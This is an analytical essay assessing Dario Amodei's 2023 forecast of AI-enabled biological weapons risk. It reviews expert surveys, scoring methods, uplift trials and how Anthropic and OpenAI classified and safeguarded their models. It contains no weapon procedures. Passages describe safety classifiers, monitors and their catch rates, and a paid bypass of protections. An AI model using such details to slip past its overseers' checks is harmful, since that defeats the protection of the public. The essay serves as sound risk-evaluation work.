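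Even so, the forecast is the closest a rival company came to agreeing with Amodei. OpenAI published it five weeks before his forecast window opened, and it implied that models able to help novices would arrive around the time he had named. The following month, OpenAI began to treat ChatGPT agent as High. It has used similar wording about much later models, writing of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 that "we are treating this launch as High capability". The forecast had said that models would reach High, and treating a model as High is a weaker claim than finding that it has reached that level.

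### What outside forecasters expected

People outside the companies, who couldn't examine unreleased models, expected the danger to come later. The largest survey of their views came out in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included heads of well-known molecular biology laboratories and think tank researchers. More than half knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% had doctorates.

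The institute asked the experts when AI would reach various levels of performance. One was outscoring the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Another was doing well on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Most of the experts thought AI would probably reach the various levels between 2030 and 2040.

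The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. Participants gave one figure with no conditions and others on the assumption that AI had reached a particular level. There were 13 such scenarios. These are the published medians for the experts:

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 | Equivalent to one in every |
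|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% | 333 years |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 250 years |

A fivefold increase in the risk of a catastrophe is alarming, but an expert who gave the 1.5% figure still thought it 98.5% likely that 2028 would pass without one. A year without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence against that forecast. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus sounds far more dangerous than getting a high score on a test, yet the median risk was slightly lower for the first (1.25%) than for the second (1.5%). This difference may mean nothing, since people find it hard to estimate probabilities this small. Some of the experts may also have assumed that a model with such a test score would have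 many other dangerous abilities.

The safeguards in the last row remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, lists protection against jailbreaking, laws in the major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, and a requirement that the most advanced models remain proprietary. That last requirement would have outlawed the approach that Zuckerberg and LeCun were defending.

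AI reached one of the survey's milestones within months. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 and found that by April 2025 it matched a group of top virologists on the test. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030, so the experts and the superforecasters were both wrong by five years or more. The institute thought that AI had probably also reached the required standard on the long-form questions.

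Yet two months later, OpenAI judged that o3 was below its High threshold, meaning it did not think the model could give novices meaningful help in making a weapon. The same model had reached a level that the median expert associated with a fivefold rise in risk. OpenAI had an interest in its conclusion, but the two judgments needn't conflict, because a high score doesn't show that novices can use what the model knows. The experts were wrong about when a model would reach that score, and they may also have been wrong about how much danger it would bring.

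The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives some support to the second possibility. The institute asked forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial of novices that Hong and colleagues later published. The superforecasters' predictions were closer than those of the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. They evidently think that much of the difficulty of causing an epidemic lies outside the skills that a laboratory trial can measure.

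### Were the outsiders later than Amodei?

Most of the experts expected the capabilities to arrive later than Amodei did, and much later if the dates are taken at face value. His window closes in July 2026, more than three years before the decade most of them predicted. They also answered well over a year after he testified, when they had better models to judge by. On the virology test, which has a clear result, he judged the pace much better than they did.

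But he had not predicted a test score, and the experts had not said when a model would supply all the missing pieces of a biological attack. The three forecasts that come closest to one another differ in nearly every respect:

| | Amodei, July 2023 | OpenAI, June 2025 | Experts in the 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen | Models supply all the missing knowledge for a large-scale attack | Models give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Models reach set levels on specific tests and tasks |
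| When | Two to three years | "Upcoming" models | Mostly 2030 to 2040 |
| How likely | "Substantial risk"; on a podcast, perhaps "50-50" | Expected | More likely than not by the date given |

The last row matters most. A person's median date is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, but they can still see a real chance of it happening much sooner. Someone who put the chance at 20% by July 2026 and 50% by 2032 would agree with Amodei's written testimony if "substantial risk" means one in five, but their median date would be about six years later than the "50-50" he gave Patel implies. How far the outsiders disagreed with Amodei therefore depends on which of his statements their forecasts are compared with.

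Amodei had also seen Anthropic's unpublished scores, while most of the people surveyed would have had to judge the trend from public results. If they had seen those scores, they might not have expected the virology result in the 2030s.

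## How precise was the two-to-three-year claim?

Amodei's key sentence could prove true on one interpretation and false on another, and how far he stood from the other forecasters also depends on what he meant. Anyone who already knows what happened can choose the interpretation that leads to the verdict they want, so it is fairer to settle the claim's meaning before scoring it.

### The five parts of the sentence

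In his written testimony, Amodei gave a period, a probability, a capability, a group of people who would gain from it, and a condition.

The period, from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026, is the clearest part. But Amodei was dating AI systems, "those we expect to see in 2-3 years", and he didn't say whether a system counts from the day a company finishes training it or the day the public can use it. He also didn't say how to count a near miss. Anthropic contrasted two to three years with "five or more", so a system that arrived in early 2027 would miss the window but still be closer to what the company expected than to what it ruled out. A dangerous model in 2024 would hardly have refuted Amodei, since he had allowed "some chance" of trouble that year, so it makes sense to treat the window as a deadline of 25 July 2026.

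The probability is much vaguer. Amodei used the phrase "substantial risk", which has no number attached, and also "likely", which normally means more than half. The best guide is his interview with Patel, where he repeated that there was "a substantial risk of it" and, two sentences later, said "It could be 50-50." If the second phrase explains the first, he meant something like 50%. Nobody at the hearing could have known that, and a senator could reasonably have taken "substantial" to mean 10%.

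The written testimony also contains a second probability with no number. Amodei wrote that there was a substantial risk that models would supply the missing knowledge, and that this "could greatly widen" the range of people able to attack. If the second outcome depends on the first, it can't be more likely than the first, and he may have thought it much less likely.

Read literally, "fill in all the missing pieces" excludes a model that supplies only most of them. But Anthropic kept its list of the pieces secret, and the list presumably differs between biological agents, so a model might supply every piece for one agent but not for another. Amodei also didn't specify how reliable the help would have to be. He had described the help that models gave in 2023 as incomplete and unreliable, which suggests that it would have to become both complete and reliable.

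In January 2026, Amodei described the capability differently in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He feared that, beyond supplying "fixed or static knowledge", a model could spend weeks or months guiding someone of average ability through a process that keeps going wrong, as technical support helps a person with a broken computer. A model could answer every question on a list correctly and still be poor at this kind of guidance.

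"Many more actors" means only that the number would rise. If 1,000 people could mount a large attack without AI, both 2,000 and a million would be many more, but they would call for very different policies. Amodei didn't say whether the newcomers would be complete novices, biologists working outside their specialism or small states. By 2026 he was more specific, describing "someone with a STEM degree but not specifically a biology degree".

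The prediction applied only if nobody put "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" in place. Amodei did not say whose models needed them. Anthropic had already added some to its own, so if one company's efforts were enough, the prediction no longer applied when he made it. He must have meant something broader, because he went on to warn that bad actors could build their own model, steal one or adapt an open one. "Appropriate" is also vague, since people can always say after a disaster that the guardrails were not appropriate.

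### Four readings

Even the word "risk" is ambiguous. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that models were approaching, or might already have reached, the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon. In June 2026, a few weeks before the window closed, he wrote that after the dangers AI already posed to cybersecurity, "biological risks may soon follow", according to the Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow*. These statements are consistent only if the risks he described in June involve more than knowledge.

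His 2023 claim has at least four possible readings:

- **A (knowledge):** a model without safeguards can supply the hard steps.
- **B (measured help):** access to such a model measurably raises a novice's chance of success.
- **C (wider ability):** more people have the practical ability to mount a large attack.
- **D (attack):** someone carries out an attack or makes a serious attempt.

These run roughly from weakest to strongest, because each requires more to change outside the computer, but satisfying a stronger one doesn't always mean satisfying the weaker ones. A model that doubled a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% would satisfy B even if it still got several of the hard steps wrong, which would make A false.

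Amodei plainly asserted A in writing and aloud. He also asserted C, using "could" in writing but speaking more firmly at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing. He never stated B in terms of novices and success rates, but Anthropic came close the day after the hearing, when it wrote about models speeding up a bad actor who otherwise had only the internet.

Amodei did not assert D. The written testimony is about the "set of people who can wreak havoc" and those with "the technical capability" to attack. It describes what people could do and doesn't predict that they will do it. The closest he or his company came was an Anthropic post saying that the risks "may be actualized". Because a model can only speed up a bad actor who is already trying, a reader could reasonably take this as a warning of real attempts. But "may" is weak, and neither the post nor Amodei's remark that without restraints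 "we're going to have a really bad time" names an attack.

In the 2026 essay, Amodei distinguished between people being able to carry out an attack and an attack happening. He did not think attacks would necessarily follow "the instant it becomes widely possible", and said he "would bet against that". He argued that people with the skill to release a plague tend to have careers and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may lack the patience for months of work, even with an AI model's guidance. He still saw a serious risk of a major attack "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted both parts of this view, but most reporters did not do the same with his 2023 testimony.

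The 2023 wording is enough to exclude D without the 2026 essay. The essay can't prove what Amodei believed in 2023, and by the time he wrote it he had an obvious reason to lower expectations of an attack. If he already held the essay's view in 2023, any forecast of an attack would have extended years past July 2026, because the forecast period would have started only once the ability was widespread.

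### Tests that someone could have fixed in 2023

Each reading needs a resolution criterion, an observable test, chosen beforehand, that decides whether the prediction came true. These are criteria that Amodei and a sceptic could have agreed on in July 2023, all with a deadline of 25 July 2026:

| Reading | The prediction comes true if... | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A: knowledge | An unmitigated model correctly answers every question on a sealed 2023 list of missing steps, at least nine times out of ten | No novice takes part |
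| B: measured help | In a randomised laboratory trial, novices with an unmitigated model complete a harmless stand-in project at least twice as often as novices with only the internet, by a margin too large to put down to chance | The trial must be very large |
| C: wider ability | A named panel of biodefence experts estimates in 2023, and again in 2026, how many people could mount a large attack, and its median rises at least tenfold, mostly because of AI | The result is an opinion |
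| D: attack | A court or government finds that someone used technical help from an AI model to attempt an attack that could have killed 1,000 people, and got at least as far as obtaining the agent | Some attempts stay secret |

The exact numbers are arbitrary, and a sceptic might have wanted tougher ones, but choosing them before the results come in matters more. All of this was feasible in 2023. The consultants at Gryphon Scientific already had a list of questions. Anthropic had proposed comparing its models with a search engine and wanted to repeat the comparison on later generations, which is nearly a test for B.

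The test for B could easily give the wrong answer if the trial is too small. If 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a trial needs more than 400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues eventually ran had fewer than 80 in each. A trial of that size would usually miss a real doubling, so the criterion should also specify that a small trial leaves the question open, rather than counting in the sceptic's favour.

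The baseline matters just as much. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* cites a complaint by the research group Epoch AI about Anthropic's 2025 planning trial. Anthropic had set its threshold for serious risk at five times the score of participants without the model, who scored 25%. That put the threshold at 125%, so either no model could have reached it or the scale went above 100%.

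On Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, traders can bet on whether Amodei's words will come true by the end of 2026, five months after his window closes. The question, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, quotes his testimony and is close to reading A. A private model would count, but a high-level plan without the important details would not. At one point traders put the chance at 64%.

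One user objected that a company whose model reached this level would probably announce only something vague. The question's author replied that a vague statement would not be enough, but that "rigorous experiments" showing expert-level knowledge of bioterrorism probably would be, and that this was roughly equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3. The equivalence stopped holding in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution while saying it didn't know whether its model required it. The equivalence had seemed sensible, but the author had not allowed for that possibility.

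Two other Manifold questions are closer to reading B. *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access to pandemic agents* required a controlled study in which people with a model got "far easier access", where access meant a theoretical plan that experts considered workable. *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* required a model to make a non-expert "significantly better" at dangerous tasks. The words "far" and "significantly" leave both criteria vague. The second question also relies on the companies' own reports unless people come to distrust them, so Anthropic could help decide whether its chief executive had been right.

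### What a score could show

Once a forecast has a probability and a criterion, there is a standard way to grade it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to grade weather forecasters without tempting them to say anything other than what they believed. In the form most people use today, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier himself added the squares for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score.)

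A forecaster who says 70% therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Other probabilities work the same way:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70%, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.21, which is 70% of 0.09 plus 30% of 0.49. Saying 90% to sound decisive, or retreating to 50%, worsens the expected score to 0.25.

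Amodei's "50-50", the only number he gave, scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the outcome can't count for or against him. His words at the hearing are harder to score, because he used both "substantial risk" and "likely" that same afternoon. Reading "substantial risk" as 20% would give him a good score if the capability failed to arrive, while reading "likely" as 70% would give him a good score if it did.

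A single score also can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. That is clear overconfidence, but one dry day wouldn't have been enough to show it, because even a calibrated forecaster who says 80% will see a dry day about one time in five.

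A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. If one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, another gives it 20%, and it happens, the first gave it two and a half times the probability that the second did. That is a small reason to trust the first forecaster somewhat more next time.

### The trouble with the guardrails

Amodei testified in order to change what Congress and the AI companies would do, so his prediction, unlike a weather forecast, could affect the outcome. If they listened and no attack followed, he could credit the guardrails, and a sceptic could answer that there had never been any danger. If an attack did follow, he could say that the guardrails had not been appropriate. So once companies have installed safeguards, neither outcome refutes C as he stated it, and the same would be true of D if he had predicted it.

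This problem affects Readings A and B much less. Researchers can test a model without its safeguards while the public uses the protected version, so the condition holds in the laboratory even if it no longer holds outside. This works only if companies run such tests and publish enough of the results for others to judge, which Anthropic did not do in 2023.

Downloadable models offer a partial test of C because users can remove their safeguards. If highly capable ones circulated for several years and experts saw no growth in the number of people able to mount an attack, that would be evidence against Amodei's claim, whatever guardrails other models had.

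He could have avoided most of the difficulty by giving two probabilities, one for a world with guardrails and one for a world without. One of them would then have applied whichever world came about. The Forecasting Research Institute later took this approach in its survey's influenza scenario.

### Does a warning have to be a bet?

A defender of Amodei could reasonably object that he was warning legislators, not entering a forecasting tournament. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of a loss, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost of preventing it. If a $2 billion safety measure would prevent an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, it is worth buying when the chance of an attack is above 2%. Someone who warned of a 10% chance would have been right to speak up, even though the attack would probably never come. Amodei told Patel much the same thing, that there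 was a substantial risk and "we don't want to take that risk".

But by the same arithmetic, a measure costing $30 billion would be worth buying at a 50% chance and a waste of money at 10%, so a vague probability can leave the decision unsettled. Amodei wanted compulsory testing, which is fairly cheap, and "substantial risk" may have been precise enough for that decision. He also told the senators that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially. To decide whether to accept that slowdown, they needed to know roughly what probability he meant by "substantial risk."

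The calculation also depends on the chance of an attack, which Amodei never gave the senators. His evidence and his "50-50" estimate were about what models would be able to do, so the senators had to guess how likely somebody was to use that capability successfully if it existed. If there was a 50% chance of the capability and a 4% chance of successful use, the chance of an attack was 2%, and the $2 billion measure would only just break even. If the chance of successful use was 40%, the chance of an attack was 20%, and the measure would be well worth the money.

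Amodei said he was naming years "to focus people's minds", but the dates are even harder to excuse as emphasis. His argument to Senator Hawley for building chip factories faster depended on the dates being roughly right. If the dangerous applications were ten years away, factories that took five to seven years to build would be ready in time.

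## What did the 2025 safeguard activations say about the models?

Both companies gave warning before they activated stronger safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its ordinary protections because it judged the model "sufficiently far below" its threshold for help with weapons. But the model had improved on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). OpenAI gave a similar warning that month about deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports.

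Amodei's forecast window opened on 25 July 2025, the second anniversary of his testimony. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 about two months earlier, on 22 May. OpenAI first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as having High capability on 17 July, eight days before the window opened, and did the same with GPT-5 on 7 August, 13 days after it opened.

### Claude Opus 4

On the day it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections" of ASL-3. In its longer report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for them and called them "a precautionary measure".

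Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was blunter in an interview with TIME. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes him as saying that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". A few paragraphs later, he says, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The two remarks are compatible, since a company can think something is possible without having shown it, but a reader who stopped after the first would conclude that Anthropic had found the model to be dangerous.

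Anthropic came closest to measuring uplift in its planning trial, in which contractors drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had only 8 to 10 people. According to the system card, the safety document released with the Claude 4 models, contractors with basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Those with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%.

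Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less between the groups would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, below the 2.8 cut-off, but Anthropic wrote that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

That caution was justified, because such a small trial can't measure the ratio precisely. Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If those margins are 95% ranges, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. The low end is below the 1.53 that Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released under ordinary protections, and the high end is far above 2.8.

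The trial could have shown that the risk from Opus 4 was acceptable, or left the matter unclear, but it could hardly have shown that the model was dangerous. As Epoch AI complained, even a perfect score would have fallen short of the cut-off of 5. Anthropic also had an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, the group with the model would have needed to score 105%.

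All the participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors in their plans. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 post on biological risk that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than the internet-only group. Opus 4 apparently helped people write much better plans, but not good enough to work.

Anthropic's other tests had cut-offs of their own, and the results were mixed:

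| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, ratio to internet-only group | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant extra risk from 5 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.80 rules it in | Lower | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second long virology task | Same | Lower | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

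On the first virology task, Opus 4 passed the threshold that Anthropic had set for ruling ASL-3 in. But the score reflects the best of five attempts, which exaggerates the model's usefulness to a novice, who couldn't tell which attempt was right. Anthropic preferred the average score on a different test for this reason. Opus 4 also improved on earlier models mostly in designing genetic sequences on a computer, and much less in writing laboratory protocols.

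Opus 4 did slightly worse than the previous model on the weapons questions. Anthropic put little trust in that result because people had graded the answers by hand.

Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte then questioned the models over three days. They noted that Opus 4 "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the path to a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

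Anthropic published no formula for combining all this. It relied on an overall judgment that Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the things that mattered. It also said it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory, and how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. These uncertainties would make it equally hard for a company to prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

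After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were needed. It wanted to have them working before they became necessary and to improve them through use. Anthropic would therefore probably have activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 even if the planning trial had produced a ratio of 1.8. The test results still mattered, because Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 once the company could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold. But the activation date depended on when the protections and a new flagship model were ready, as well as on the model's capabilities.

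### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with the ability to operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI said that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High and that ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement. It argued that each recent step might look minor, but that several together could carry a model over the threshold. This is a sensible rule for a company that releases models often, because otherwise it could compare each model with the last one and never find a reason to act. The rule also means that OpenAI could activate the safeguards without ChatGPT agent being much better than o3.

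On several tests it did no better than earlier models. In one, OpenAI asked it 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average of 40% on those questions, so by then the test was of little use for telling which models were dangerous.

Another test had 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. ChatGPT agent had the best score of any model, but it was below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3, just above that median, but lowered the figure after doing more to exclude answers the model could have found online.

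Eight staff members of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio also tested the model without its safeguards. They found it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that involve retrieving and analysing many sources, where it was better. It failed 15 virology questions that o3 also usually got wrong. But it correctly answered four of ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

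That gain is relevant to Amodei's argument because he had worried about knowledge scattered across many textbooks. But it was small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 typically failed, which left a new model much more room to score above o3 than below it. On two other sets of questions ChatGPT agent scored below o3, apparently because the product changed during SecureBio's testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of doing long searches.

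OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with an unmitigated version of the model. They rated it about as good as a specialist on knowledge and troubleshooting questions, and thought it might compress days of research into minutes. It did worse on tasks that required operating software, partly because of technical glitches.

The experts expected the largest benefits to go to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment. Both groups know more than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High. The experts thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills. The model also still got details wrong in ways that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

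For the Critical threshold, specialists from the firm Signature Science examined whether the model could help design new biological threats. They found that it could summarise published work well, but saw no significant uplift beyond existing resources.

OpenAI tested novices to check its safeguards. It recruited contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them two 60-minute quizzes on how to produce dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without any language model. On the quiz about the first biological agent, participants averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the quiz about the second, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

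OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and concluded that there wasn't one. But the participants used a version of the model with its protections on, and if those protections worked, they would have lowered the scores regardless of the model's capability. The quiz results are therefore mildly reassuring about the product, but they don't show whether the model without its protections had High capability.

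### GPT-5 and its rivals

Three weeks later, OpenAI made an even weaker claim about GPT-5. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company repeated that it had no definitive evidence and added that the model "remains on the cusp" of being able to help a novice. It treated gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", whereas for ChatGPT agent it had pointed to an improvement over earlier models.

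OpenAI had built a new test of 156 questions about subtle mistakes in carrying out laboratory protocols that were not available online. GPT-5 beat o3 on it by one percentage point. On the unpublished test of tacit knowledge that OpenAI had written with Gryphon Scientific, o3 still scored higher than GPT-5.

SecureBio's comparison also included Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. These are the scores for the versions with ordinary safety training, which rarely refused the questions:

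| SecureBio test | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 44.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% | Not given |
| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| "World Class Biology" | 44.1% | 47.6% | 37.4% | Not given |

OpenAI kept o3 below High in April 2025 and treated GPT-5 as High in August, but these numbers show a much smaller change in ability than the change in classification suggests. OpenAI may have been too relaxed about o3 or unusually careful about GPT-5. Either way, the classification is a poor guide to when its models became more dangerous.

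Grok 4 scored in much the same range on three of the four tests, so anyone who thought GPT-5 needed precautions had reason to think the same of xAI's model. But scores on test questions can't show whether Grok 4 would help a novice, and the public had little other evidence. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, lists a human uplift trial for Anthropic and "None" for Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and two Chinese companies.

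That makes it hard to rank the models by danger from how the companies acted in 2025. Anthropic had to act because its trial with human participants gave an ambiguous result, and a company that ran no such trial would have had no such result to act on.

### The safeguards

At Anthropic, separate AI models called classifiers scan users' requests and Claude's replies in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, which at first covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate systems check conversations afterwards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find general ways to defeat the protections. Perrigo reports that one researcher earned $25,000 for finding such a flaw, which Anthropic then fixed. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run Claude without any safeguards. One control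 limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of such a large file.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two monitors. The first quickly flags anything related to biology, and the second checks whether the user may see it. Staff can ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about a third of its alarms were false. Such safeguards can hinder legitimate researchers, so Anthropic offered exemptions to vetted organisations, and OpenAI was planning to do the same.

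### From "cannot rule out" to "we judge"

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. In September it still described the decision to apply them as precautionary. It released Claude Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 in November, according to that model's *System Card* (2025), and did the same with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.5* that by the time of Opus 4.5 the company was already giving priority to preparing for ASL-4, the next level up, for these weapons.

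In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy, which put less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on judging the overall risk. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, describes the change. It also lists the threshold for known weapons, now called CB-1, as "likely crossed". The higher threshold, CB-2, is for novel weapons. The phrase "cannot rule out" became less important partly because the policy no longer depended on it, so its disappearance is not by itself new evidence about the models.

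On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities. It made a stronger claim about what the model could do for a different group, writing that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic qualified this claim only with "we think", and it had said nothing so firm about Opus 4.

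A year after the first activation, Anthropic was more confident that its best model, Mythos 5, would help a capable, well-resourced team than that it would help the beginners for whom it had originally written the threshold. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the model's release, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons.

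Its wording over the next few months was as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | "treat" as having the capability | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | "treat" | Not crossed |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "judge" that it has the capability | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
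| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | "treat" | Not crossed |

When Anthropic published the Opus 5 assessment, one day before the end of Amodei's three-year period, it was still treating the model as capable without stating that it was. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 stated the finding directly: "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again used the word "treat" instead of stating that the model was capable.

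These verbs may not reflect different beliefs about the two models. Anthropic also wrote that Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across its biological and chemical tests, so it would be odd for the company to believe that one model had the capability but doubt that the other did. Different people may have drafted the two summaries. The evidence that Anthropic moved from taking a precaution to reporting a finding therefore depends heavily on one sentence, although the remark about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers also supports it. OpenAI made no comparable move when it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it was still "treating" as High.

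Anthropic doesn't apply the CB-1 label to all its models. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives "limited" uplift to attackers who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was somewhat uncertain about this too.

Anthropic's conduct may be better evidence of its beliefs than its wording. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked" so that it could offer the model to people in other fields. That is an expensive precaution for a company that sells access to its models, and it blocks far more than the narrow filter of May 2025 did. Opus 5.5 launched with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

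### The higher threshold

Anthropic has not found that any of its models crosses the CB-2 threshold, which concerns whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist. It wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and that these limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human expertise.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that most of the case for staying below CB-2 comes from red teaming by experts and non-experts. In those sessions, the model fell short on strategic judgment, on producing ideas of expert quality and on matching its confidence to the reliability of its technical advice. These failures are relevant because a team would want this kind of judgment from a leading scientist. They are also hard for outsiders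 to check because no score measures them, and other experts might have been more impressed.

Anthropic also changed the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated definition for novel weapons among recent changes to the company's policy. The June verdict on Mythos 5 and the autumn verdicts on its successors may therefore be based on slightly different definitions, which makes it harder to tell whether the models were getting closer to the threshold.

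Anthropic released its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November and reached the same verdict, that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has the biology safeguards, but organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for access to the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

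## Do experiments show that models help novices?

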